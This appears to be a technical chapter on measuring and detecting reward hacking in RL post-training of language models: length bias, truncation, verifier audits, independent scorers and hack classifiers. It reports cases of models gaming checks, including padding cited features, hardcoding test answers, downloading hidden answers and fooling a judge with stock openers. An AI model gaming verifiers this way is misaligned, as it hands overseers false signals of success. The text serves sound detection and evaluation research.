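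*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when right answers are already longer than wrong ones, so a model can't hack the reward through length. But its calculation leaves out the division by length, which is the source of the bias in wrong answers. In the calculation, every token carries its answer's full advantage of +1 or −1. If a group has two right answers of 800 tokens and two wrong ones of 400, the advantages sum to 2 × 800 − 2 × 400 = +800. Almost every token is a choice to continue instead of stopping, so the update favours continuing. If the right answers were the shorter ones, the sum would be −800, and the update would favour stopping.

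Researchers also disagree about which way of averaging makes answers longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, attributes the growth to weighting all tokens equally. Its model used more and more tokens on problems it could already solve, and a later stage of training switched to averaging within each answer. Verma recommends the same switch when length gradually increases but accuracy doesn't. However, averaging within each answer means dividing by its length, and Liu and colleagues removed that division.

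Both can be right, because the effect of averaging within each answer depends on how often the model solves the problem. On problems it usually solves, averaging gives short right answers the most weight, which should reduce token use, but on problems it usually fails, averaging penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. Before changing the loss, a team needs to know whether the model's right answers or its wrong ones are getting longer.

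### Scorers that prefer long answers

A program that checks only the final answer doesn't directly reward length, but a learned scorer can. Early evidence came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), a study by Singhal and colleagues, first released in 2023, found that much of the gain in reward came from longer answers rather than better ones. Wang and colleagues explain that a single score can't capture everything people value, so easily measured traits such as length dominate it. Adding words is also easier for the policy than improving its reasoning.

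A length-matched comparison can separate the two. The team sorts answers into length groups and compares scores before and after training within each group. In this invented example, the scorer marks answers out of 10.

| Answer length | Share before | Share after | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 80% | 20% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 200 words or more | 20% | 80% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
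| All answers | 100% | 100% | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Neither group improved, so the whole 1.2-mark rise in the average comes from the model writing more long answers. The gain could still be real, because a longer answer may contain information that the reader needs. Someone has to judge whether the extra text is useful, because the training scorer can't measure that.

### When a token limit cuts off answers

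Every evaluation limits how many tokens a model may generate. A response that reaches the limit usually stops before the final answer, and the scoring program counts it as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect by changing only this limit for Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school math problems.

| Token limit | Answers that reached the limit | Accuracy |
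|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

If training halved the length of every answer and changed nothing else, the trained model would score the same with a 256-token limit as the original does with 512. Its accuracy at 256 tokens would appear to rise from 52% to 92%, but at 1,024 tokens accuracy would barely change. Shorter answers save money for anyone who pays by the token, but the 40-point gain would not mean that the model reasons better.

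An earlier evaluation by Verma shows how a low token limit can make a good model look broken. Verma had trained a model by on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on the weaker model's own answers. The first test allowed 512 tokens with thinking mode on. The model used them all on reasoning before it reached a final answer, and the scoring program picked up an intermediate number instead. Verma then allowed 2,048 tokens, turned thinking mode off and accepted only answers in a marked box. The trained model scored 90.5% and the starting model 89.5%.

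Verma changed three settings at once and gives no score for the first test, so the effect of the limit alone is unknown. The corrected result is also not clear evidence of improvement, because a one-point lead on 200 questions is a difference of only two answers.

Token limits also affect training. If some answers in a group finish correctly and others are cut off, the truncated ones get a negative advantage, which pushes the policy towards shorter answers. If they are all cut off, the policy may learn nothing. In Verma's first attempt at Countdown, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. In the third version, the limit was 1,024, only about 3% of answers reached it, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

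Raising the limit on response length doesn't always change a conclusion. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used repeated answers to identify which training questions are difficult for a model. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of cut-off answers from 9.6% to 3.2%. The sets of difficult questions identified at the two limits overlapped by 90%, about the same as the sets from two tests with the same limit (88%).

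Comparisons are harder to interpret when two models reach the length limit at different rates. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the model trained with one method reached a 2,048-token limit in 41.9% of its answers on a general-knowledge test, and the model trained with the other did so in 35.5%. On a mathematics task, the shares were 25.7% and 12.5%. The researchers' written plan was to report this comparison only descriptively, because it mixes answer quality with how often the models finish.

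### How to check length

A team can begin by plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately on a fixed set of development questions. If the wrong answers grow while the right ones don't, the loss is a likely cause. But the average length of wrong answers can also rise because the model now fails a different mix of questions. Suppose a model fails 50 easy questions with 200 tokens each and 50 hard ones with 1,000 tokens each, so its average wrong answer has 600 tokens. If it learns to answer all the easy questions correctly, the average rises to 1,000 even if its wrong answers to the hard ones stay the same length. The team can avoid this problem by comparing lengths only on questions that both checkpoints get wrong.

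The team should also report the token limit, the median and maximum answer lengths, the share of answers that reached the limit, and the rule that makes the software stop. Verma chooses the limit by raising it on separate questions until almost no answers reach it and the score stops improving.

If a longer limit would take too much compute, the share of cut-off answers still bounds how much of a gain truncation could explain. Suppose the scoring program counts every cut-off answer as wrong, and 9% of the starting model's answers reach the limit. Letting them finish could raise its score by at most 9 points. Truncation could therefore explain all of an 8-point gain, but at most 9 points of a 12-point gain.

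Models should have equal token budgets for the same reason that they should have equal numbers of attempts. Plotting accuracy at several token limits is better than comparing the models at only one, and it need not require more test runs. If the prompt doesn't mention the limit, the limit doesn't affect the tokens before it, so the team can test both models once with a generous limit, then cut the saved answers at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and score them again.

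*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) reports a gain that longer output can't explain. The model generated an average of 9,803 tokens per task before training and 9,733 after two rounds. The number of tasks it passed per 100,000 tokens rose from 1.12 to 2.52, which corresponds to an increase in pass rate from about 11% to 24.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.7% of the tasks with about a third as many tokens, so the trained model had caught up much more in accuracy than in efficiency.

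Passes per token should not be the main metric, because very short answers can inflate it. A model that passes only 10% of its tasks but uses 100 tokens on each would get 100 passes per 100,000 tokens.

Under the sample plan for recipes A and B, the team reads 200 answers if mean length doubles. Both DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B would have triggered this check while their accuracy was rising, so triggering it should not count as a failure.

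### Hacks that leave length unchanged

A model can exploit a scorer without writing more, in which case a plot of total length would stay flat. If the scorer overvalues cited reasons, for instance, the model can fit more of them into the same number of words. The next section describes an experiment in which this happened.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a scorer, such as a preference for long answers, shifts training pressure towards its other biases. After a team adds a length penalty, response length may therefore return to normal while the model increasingly exploits another bias.

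It is more useful to count features the scorer may overvalue, such as citations, headings, flattering phrases or statements of confidence, than to measure length. Reading a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers from early and late in training can suggest which features to count. A script can then track them for the rest of the run, per answer and per 100 words, because the count per answer also rises when answers get longer.

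## Comparing the training reward with an independent scorer

Entropy, length and counts of suspicious features can show that a policy has changed, but not whether its answers are still right. To check the answers, a team can score the same checkpoints with a second measure that training never used. If the training reward keeps rising while the second score stalls or falls, the policy has probably learned to exploit the verifier.

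Suppose the verifier accepts a share p of all answers, including every correct one, and a share q of the accepted answers are wrong. The training reward is then p, while the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 50% to 90% and q from 20% to 60%, correct answers fall from 40% to 36%. If q rises only to 40%, correct answers increase to 54%. The reward rises by the same amount in both cases, so you can't distinguish them from the reward alone.

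The training reward and the independent score may also diverge late in a run. Moya and colleagues simulated simple one-step choice problems with a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. When wrong answers made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness rose along with the reward. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so an early comparison would have shown no problem.

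Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using one learned scorer as a synthetic stand-in for the true reward. They found that the loss of true reward grew as they optimized harder against an imperfect scorer.

### Scoring the same answers twice

Both scorers should grade the same saved answers. If the training reward comes from training prompts and the second score from new questions, a gap may mean only that the model memorized the training prompts. Grading both sets of answers with both scorers distinguishes memorization from disagreement between the scorers. In this invented example, every score starts at 60%.

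| What happened | Verifier, training prompts | Verifier, new questions | Second scorer, training prompts | Second scorer, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | 80% | 78% | 79% | 77% |
| It memorized the training prompts | 80% | 61% | 79% | 60% |
| It exploited the verifier | 80% | 78% | 61% | 60% |

### What makes a scorer independent

A scorer is independent of the verifier if it makes different mistakes, whatever its name and whoever built it. Suppose training raises the verifier's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, and all of the increase consists of wrong answers. If the second scorer also accepts 80% of those wrong answers, it will show a gain of 16 points, so 80% of the hacked gain survives the check. If it accepts 10% of them, it will show a gain of only 2 points. In general,

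measured gain = real gain + shared fraction × hacked gain

A team can't infer the shared fraction from a high rate of agreement between the two scorers. If the verifier wrongly accepts 20 of 1,000 answers, a scorer that agrees with it on 95% of the answers could accept all 20 or none of them. A team can estimate the fraction by collecting answers that the verifier accepted and a careful person found wrong, then running the second scorer on them. If the second scorer accepts 5 of 50, the shared fraction is about 10%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 21%. These answers should come from late in training, when the policy may make errors that its starting model never made.

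Using another company's language model as the second scorer may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. A scorer that works differently is more promising. According to the same survey, a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. The rule-based checker would be a good check on a policy trained with the language-model verifier, as long as the team allows for its false rejections.

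### An experiment with an exactly known true score

Most studies can only estimate true quality, but Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can calculate it. A "gate" allows or blocks a request by an AI agent according to ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. The model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can try them all and find every smallest set of features that settles the decision.

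The true score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient set that the explanation includes), minus deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features matter and the explanation cites those three plus five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.55.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of seven flawed verifiers, and with the exact score as a control. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on 96 test cases from gates that it never trained on. Where the table lists two scores for one setting, they come from two seeds.

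| Verifier | How it works | Final true score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score (control) | Uses the true score | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features settle the decision, but ignores irrelevant extras | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
| Recall only | Checks that needed features are present, but ignores extras | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Outcome only | Checks only whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 | Starved |
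| Extraction noise | Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678, 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% | Diluted |
| Coarse categories | Can't distinguish related features | 0.844, 0.806 | Mostly harmless |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.875, 0.840 | Harmless |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 | Harmless |

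With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. In the first run, the verifier's score on the test cases was 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. That drop is only about 2.4 standard errors, but the control runs, which trained on the exact score, reached 0.871 on average. The flawed verifier therefore left the true score about 0.20 lower than the control, and a team without the control would have seen less than a third of that loss. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, but the explanations became about ten words shorter, so a check on length alone would have missed the padding.

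The outcome-only verifier gave almost every answer full marks because nearly all of them stated the right decision. Rewards within a group were therefore usually equal, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Extraction noise instead weakened the learning signal at every step and made the verifier's scores understate how good the policy was.

The outdated verifier also gave low scores. In its first run, the training reward ended at about 0.62, although the true score on the test cases was 0.875. The policy had still improved about as much as in the control runs. A constant gap between the curves is therefore weak evidence of hacking, and a team should check whether the curves move in different directions.

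Even a correct second score can hide the damage if it is an average. Arunkumar and colleagues tested six models on 80 cases from five real access policies. The padding model had the highest F1, at 0.779, versus 0.728 for the model before any training. It cited nearly every feature, which raised its recall to 0.965 but left its precision at 0.702, close to the lowest of the six. The F1 intervals all overlap, so its lead means little, but a reader who saw only F1 would have had no reason to suspect this model. Reporting precision and recall separately would have shown the problem.

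### Auditing a verifier before training

A team can test a verifier without training anything by giving it answers whose quality is already known. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 cases: fully correct, partly correct, padded with every feature, bare (only the decision), wrong about the decision, and citing only irrelevant features. They then measured two things:

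- Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives a higher score to the worse of two answers, with a tie counting as half an error.
- The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true score. A positive value means the verifier is too generous.

Suppose three answers have true scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, and the verifier gives them 1.0, 0.7 and 0.9. It ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, so its selection error is 1/3. The signed gap is (0 + 0.1 + 0.6) / 3, or +0.23. A verifier that subtracted 0.2 from every true score would have a signed gap of −0.2 but no selection error. GRPO would produce the same update from its scores as from the true scores, because it compares each answer's score with the group's average.

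The next table gives the audit results for the training gates and how far the final true score fell below the average of the exact-score runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Loss of true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.158 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.179 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.193, 0.223 |
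| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.006 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.027, 0.065 |

Verifiers with a selection error below 0.1 did little harm. The researchers had expected the policy to hack the language-model judge, which gave generous scores early in training, but the judge's low selection error correctly indicated that the run would be harmless. They tested only one language-model judge, in a single run.

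They also fitted a formula in which the loss is proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that produce an update. Its slope was 2.3 times steeper for generous verifiers than for strict ones, so they conclude that a team forced to choose should prefer a strict verifier. The table only weakly supports this advice, because the sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise had similar selection errors and did similar damage. The slope is steeper because the sufficiency runs did that damage with little more than half as many updates.

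The second round of experiments supports the advice better. The researchers rewrote the training program in different software and varied the model, the size of the trainable part and the number format. With matching settings, the sufficiency verifier lowered the score by 0.083 and 0.093 across two seeds, while 15% noise lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The average loss from the sufficiency verifier was 0.218 in the original software, but the losses in the ten new runs ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and three were within two standard errors of zero. For one run, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 and the researchers observed 0.084. They tested and ruled out several explanations, including the number format and the size of the trainable part. They think a model must be fairly competent before it can exploit the verifier, because a weak version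 of one model lost only 0.017 and a better-prepared version lost 0.087. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

An audit can therefore show that a verifier is exploitable, but not how much the run will lose. It also can't detect an exploit that the probe answers don't contain. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a check on several flawed ways of scoring a word-guessing game. A scoring rule passed if a competent player scored at least 1.5 times as much as a random one and the score had a correlation of at least 0.30 with fast, successful play. One rule gave more points for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place, and it still passed, with a ratio of 1.72 and a correlation of 0.67. But when the reward was added up over all turns, a player who deliberately collected misplaced letters could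 score 3.2 to 3.4 points, compared with about 2 for a fast solver, and ordinary games had not revealed this exploit.

Probe answers should therefore include deliberate attempts to cheat. For a mathematics verifier, these could include empty answers, answers that list several numbers, and stock phrases with no solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted the opening words of a solution as a solution. After a policy was trained against that judge, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

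### Weak and strong graders for open questions

Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer that a program can check, so training often uses a rubric for each question that lists what a good answer should contain. A language model grades the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The grader may apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric may leave out something important.

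They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). As a reference, a panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, the weak grader matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader matched it on 92% of each.

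With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The two scores stayed close together with the strong grader.

The researchers also calculated an exploitation rate at each checkpoint, every 25 training iterations. This rate is the share of the training grader's newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

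| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This rate can rise partly because genuine improvements run out and mistakes become a larger share of the new credits, so it is best read together with the panel's score. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gives further evidence. With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. The training reward did not indicate that the weak-grader run should have stopped at step 200.

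The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for claims the answer did not state, or for discussing a related topic instead of the required point. Replacing one language-model grader with another may therefore reduce the number of errors without making the remaining ones independent.

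The panel used the same rubrics as the training graders, so it could not detect flaws in the rubrics. To look for such flaws, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the starting model and the medical model trained with the strong grader, first with the rubric and then without it. The judges chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

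A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight was for including something in the answer, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. The policy could gain points by writing more, even if some of it was wrong. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to including things, so the strong-grader model's rising HealthBench score does not show whether its answers had become better overall.

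Each setup had only one training seed, but the comparison between graders is still fairly convincing because the same pattern appeared in both subjects, and the weak grader's exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points in larger models.

Having three leading models grade every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers tested a signal that needs no grader. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and calculated how much removing the rubric lowered the probability of those answers. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy now writes rubric-following answers without being shown the rubric. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A team could use it to decide when to run a full comparison, but it can't reveal flaws in the rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric.

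### A search agent that earned more and answered worse

Verma gave a search agent a reward that was a weighted sum of five parts. The agent earned points for how closely its answer matched the known answer, and for using words that appeared in the retrieved text (grounding). It lost points for making many searches, repeating them, or writing invalid commands. A wrong answer could therefore still earn points for grounding.

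| Step | Training reward | Exact-match accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor |

By step 1,000, the agent's accuracy on the held-out questions had dropped by almost 7 points, although it looked efficient, with a grounding score of about 88% and about one search per question. The drop was a warning about 300 steps before the reward collapsed and answers reached the length limit. Verma doubled that limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so truncation was not the underlying cause.

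The drop in accuracy is not conclusive on its own. If the test had about 36 questions from each of six datasets, roughly the size of Verma's routine checks during training, a 7-point drop would be about 1.7 standard errors. The later collapse makes it more likely that the decline was real.

Verma's remedy was to make the other parts of the reward depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

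Here F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the known one, and σ(F1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F1)). The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The next table compares the two formulas on invented policies with a grounding weight of 0.5 and no penalties. Each answer is either perfect or completely wrong, and perfect and wrong answers are equally likely to be grounded.

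| Policy | Correct answers | Grounded answers | Weighted sum | Reward tied to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 27% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Later | 20% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Unlike the weighted sum, the new formula doesn't reward the later policy for getting worse. But it cancels the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so the agent can make any number of useless searches without penalty on a question it fails. In a later comparison, a version without the multiplier did worse than the full recipe but did not collapse, so a weighted sum doesn't always lead to collapse.

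The exact-match score was not fully independent of the reward, because both used the same answer key and a wrong entry would have affected both. The exact-match score could still expose this hack because it gave no credit for grounding or efficient searching. A second scorer needs to be independent of the part of the reward that the policy exploits.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete training log cannot reveal whether the verifier accepts wrong answers, although detecting hacking from the logs would take fewer resources than using an independent scorer. Suppose the verifier accepts both A and B as answers to a question, but only one of them is correct. The verifier behaves the same way whichever one it is, so the logs are the same.

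A program that reads only the logs and labels A as correct is therefore wrong in the second world. Any change to training that makes B less likely suppresses a wrong answer in the first world but a correct one in the second. So no method that relies only on logs from this verifier, however many it has, is guaranteed to identify the wrong answers or to reduce them without also reducing correct ones.

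The proof also assumes that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct answer. It rules out guarantees, but a program with outside information about what typical hacks look like may still find many of them.

Correctness labels for even some of the answers can help separate correct answers from wrong ones that earn the same reward. In the experiment with the two-digit verifier, 99.4% of the trained model's answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added an adjustment to each update that made known wrong answers less likely without, to a first approximation, slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a random quarter of them. Those checks were always right, which is much easier to arrange for a digit puzzle than for medical advice.

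A small audit is also enough to rule out widespread hacking. If a reliable person checks 60 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no errors, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. Answers used to correct the training can't serve as this test, so the team needs a fresh sample.

### When the independent scorer is wrong

Under the sample plan for recipes A and B, recipe B can't succeed if an independent scorer rejects more than 5% of the answers that the verifier accepted. A scorer that wrongly rejects 6% of correct answers would fail B even if it had no hacks at all. The team can correct for this if it knows how the scorer treats answers of known quality:

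share of hacks = (share rejected − false rejection rate) / (detection rate − false rejection rate)

The detection rate is the share of hacks that the scorer rejects. For example, a scorer might reject 90% of hacks and 6% of correct answers. If it rejects 15% of the answers that the verifier accepted, then about 11% of the answers the verifier accepted are hacks.

The team should measure both rates again late in training, because they can change as the policy does. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, tested outside reinforcement learning, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They also describe policies that were trained against one judge, which reasons before giving a score, and fooled another judge held back for evaluation. These policies' outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

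A second scorer may also measure the wrong goal. In the word-guessing experiments, the author deliberately trained one policy to exploit a flawed reward. Its win rate rose from 53.0% to 64.5%, but it took more turns, and a score that also rewarded speed fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A scorer that counted only wins would have shown an improvement.

An independent scorer gradually becomes less independent as a team uses it to choose between training changes. If the team tries 30 changes to a recipe and keeps those that score highest, it favours changes that exploit the scorer's mistakes, even though no update used the score. Another policy in the word-guessing experiments passed a check against the true score but failed when the author repeated the test, and was withdrawn as a lucky selection.

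A team can limit this by using one scorer to monitor runs and choose checkpoints, and a different one, with new questions, for the final evaluation. The final scorer should make few of the same errors as the verifier or the monitoring scorer. If the two curves diverge, someone still has to read the disputed answers to find out which scorer is right.

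## Searching outputs for exploited loopholes

A gap between two scores is a reason to suspect hacking, but it doesn't show what share of rewarded answers are hacks. To estimate that share, a team can read a random sample of answers, run a classifier over a larger sample, or retest the trained model after closing the loophole.

### What counts as a hack

The measured hack rate depends heavily on what counts as a hack. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit. On 145 problems with clear instructions, Claude Code wrote the expected test answers into its program in 2.1% of cases. In another 20.7%, it wrote a heuristic that might pass many of the tests but did not solve the problem in general. The hack rate is therefore about 2% if heuristics are excluded and 23% if they are included, so the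 team should choose a definition before anyone starts reading outputs.

Some apparent hacks are signs of a broken task. In nine other problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, and all three agents in the study hardcoded answers far more often. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on training a 35-billion-parameter model, describes tasks that required image understanding but provided no working tool for it, so the model could earn a reward by making up a plausible answer. Anyone reviewing outputs should therefore also record whether the task could be solved honestly.

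### Reading a random sample

The team should draw the sample at random from all rewarded outputs. Looking at the most suspicious outputs first is a good way to find hacks, but hacks will be more common among them than in the run as a whole.

If a reader finds no hacks in n outputs, the highest plausible hack rate h is the one at which n clean outputs in a row would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − h)^n = 0.05, which gives h ≈ 3/n

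| Outputs read without finding a hack | Highest plausible hack rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a reader finds no hacks in 300 outputs, the true rate could still be about 1%. If they find three, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

These limits assume that the reader recognizes every hack and that the outputs are independent, but outputs from the same task usually aren't independent. An audit of 4,352 attempts in *Occamy-1.0* confirmed four hacks, all from repeated attempts at one task. Suppose 3% of tasks have a loophole and the model always exploits it. A sample of ten outputs from each of 30 tasks has a 40% chance of missing every hack, but a sample of one output from each of 300 tasks will almost certainly include at least one.

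A sample of rewarded outputs also leaves out failed exploits. Gabor and colleagues found hardcoded solutions that did not pass even the visible tests. Such failures don't inflate the reward, but they show that the policy has started attempting exploits, so it is worth reading a small separate sample of unrewarded outputs.

### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier, often a language model with instructions for spotting hacks, can check far more outputs than a person can. It will miss some hacks and flag some clean outputs. If d is the share of hacks that it detects and f is the share of clean outputs that it wrongly flags, the correction given earlier for an independent scorer puts the hack rate at

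h = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a classifier flags 6% of all outputs, and is known to detect 80% of hacks and wrongly flag 3% of clean outputs. The estimated hack rate is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the classifier would catch about 31 of the estimated 39 hacks and also flag about 29 clean outputs, so almost half of its alarms would be false.

The estimate is only as good as the values of d and f, which come from outputs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an error bar that includes this uncertainty. If s is the share flagged among n outputs, and people have labelled m₁ hacks and m₀ clean outputs, then without the paper's adjustments for small samples

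standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n + (1 − h)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² d(1 − d)/m₁) / (d − f)

With 2,000 classified outputs, 50 labelled hacks and 200 labelled clean outputs, the 95% interval around the 3.9% estimate runs from 0.6% to 7.2%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate f, because almost all outputs are clean and f applies to every clean output. Labelling 1,000 clean outputs instead of 200 narrows the interval to between 1.9% and 5.9%, while labelling more hacks would barely change it.

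A team can avoid estimating d and f by reading every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the classifier flags 120 of 2,000 outputs and a reader confirms 62 of them as hacks. The reader then checks 300 of the 1,880 unflagged outputs and finds three more hacks, which implies about 19 among all 1,880. The estimated total is about 81 hacks, or 4% of outputs, with a range of roughly 3.3% to 5.8%. This method requires reading 420 outputs and gives a narrower range than the correction with 1,000 labelled clean outputs.

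### Checking the classifier against human labels

A classifier that does well on a balanced test may raise mostly false alarms on real outputs. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people labelled 120 decisions by language-model judges. The two people agreed with each other 93% of the time, and the judges agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. The human labels confirmed 91% of the judges' positive labels, and the judges found 86% of the items that people had labelled positive. About half of the items were positive, so these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 10%. If 2% of outputs were hacks, only 15% of the outputs flagged by such a judge would be real hacks.

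The test also needs enough hacks to estimate the detection rate. GPT-5 caught all four hacks in the clearly specified problems that *EvilGenie* used to compare judges, but that result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%. The paper also only spot-checked the solutions that no detector had flagged, so its hack rates are lower bounds.

Agreement between two classifiers is no substitute for human labels, because both can be wrong together. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two language-model judges that agreed on 93.6% of runs. In 25 cases with human labels, each judge matched the human label in only 19, and the human label differed in five of the 23 cases where the judges agreed. The researchers chose these cases as an audit of disagreements, so 76% is not an estimate of the judges' accuracy on typical runs.

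The records available to the classifier also limit its accuracy. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that earned the same reward for matching company records. One agent worked from the data it had received, and the other downloaded the hidden answers. No one could tell from the final files alone which agent had cheated. On a set of human-labelled agent runs, a detector that read only the transcripts reached 36% accuracy, while one that also used records from the testing infrastructure reached 96%.

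Reference labels can also be wrong. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a detector on 553 responses from a coding model and counted 14 false alarms. A language-model judge had marked hacking-related passages in ten of the 14. The official labels came from rules that checked only the final answer, so they missed one response that had settled on an exploit but ended before writing any code. Someone should read the apparent false alarms before using them to calculate f.

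The labelled outputs should come from the model under test, because a classifier's error rates can differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied judges that marked answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 38 percentage points for one model but only 9 for another. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one of them can reverse which model appears better. The same can happen with hack rates. If a classifier flags 6% of the outputs from both recipe A and recipe B, with a 3% false-alarm rate for each, but detects 80% of A's hacks and only 40% of B's, the corrected hack rates are 3.9% for A and 8.1% for B.

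### Testing again with the loophole closed

Once a team knows how a hack works, it can fix the verifier and test the trained model again. It should also run the starting model in the fixed environment. In this invented example, the starting model never uses the loophole.

| Model | Score with the loophole open | Score with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% |
| Trained model | 90% | 30% |

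The trained model has improved by 10 points, and the other 60 points of its apparent gain depend on the loophole. The hack rate can differ from those 60 points because a model that can no longer cheat may solve some of the same problems honestly. Scoring the saved answers with the fixed verifier shows how many of them were right, while generating new answers shows what the model can do with the loophole closed.

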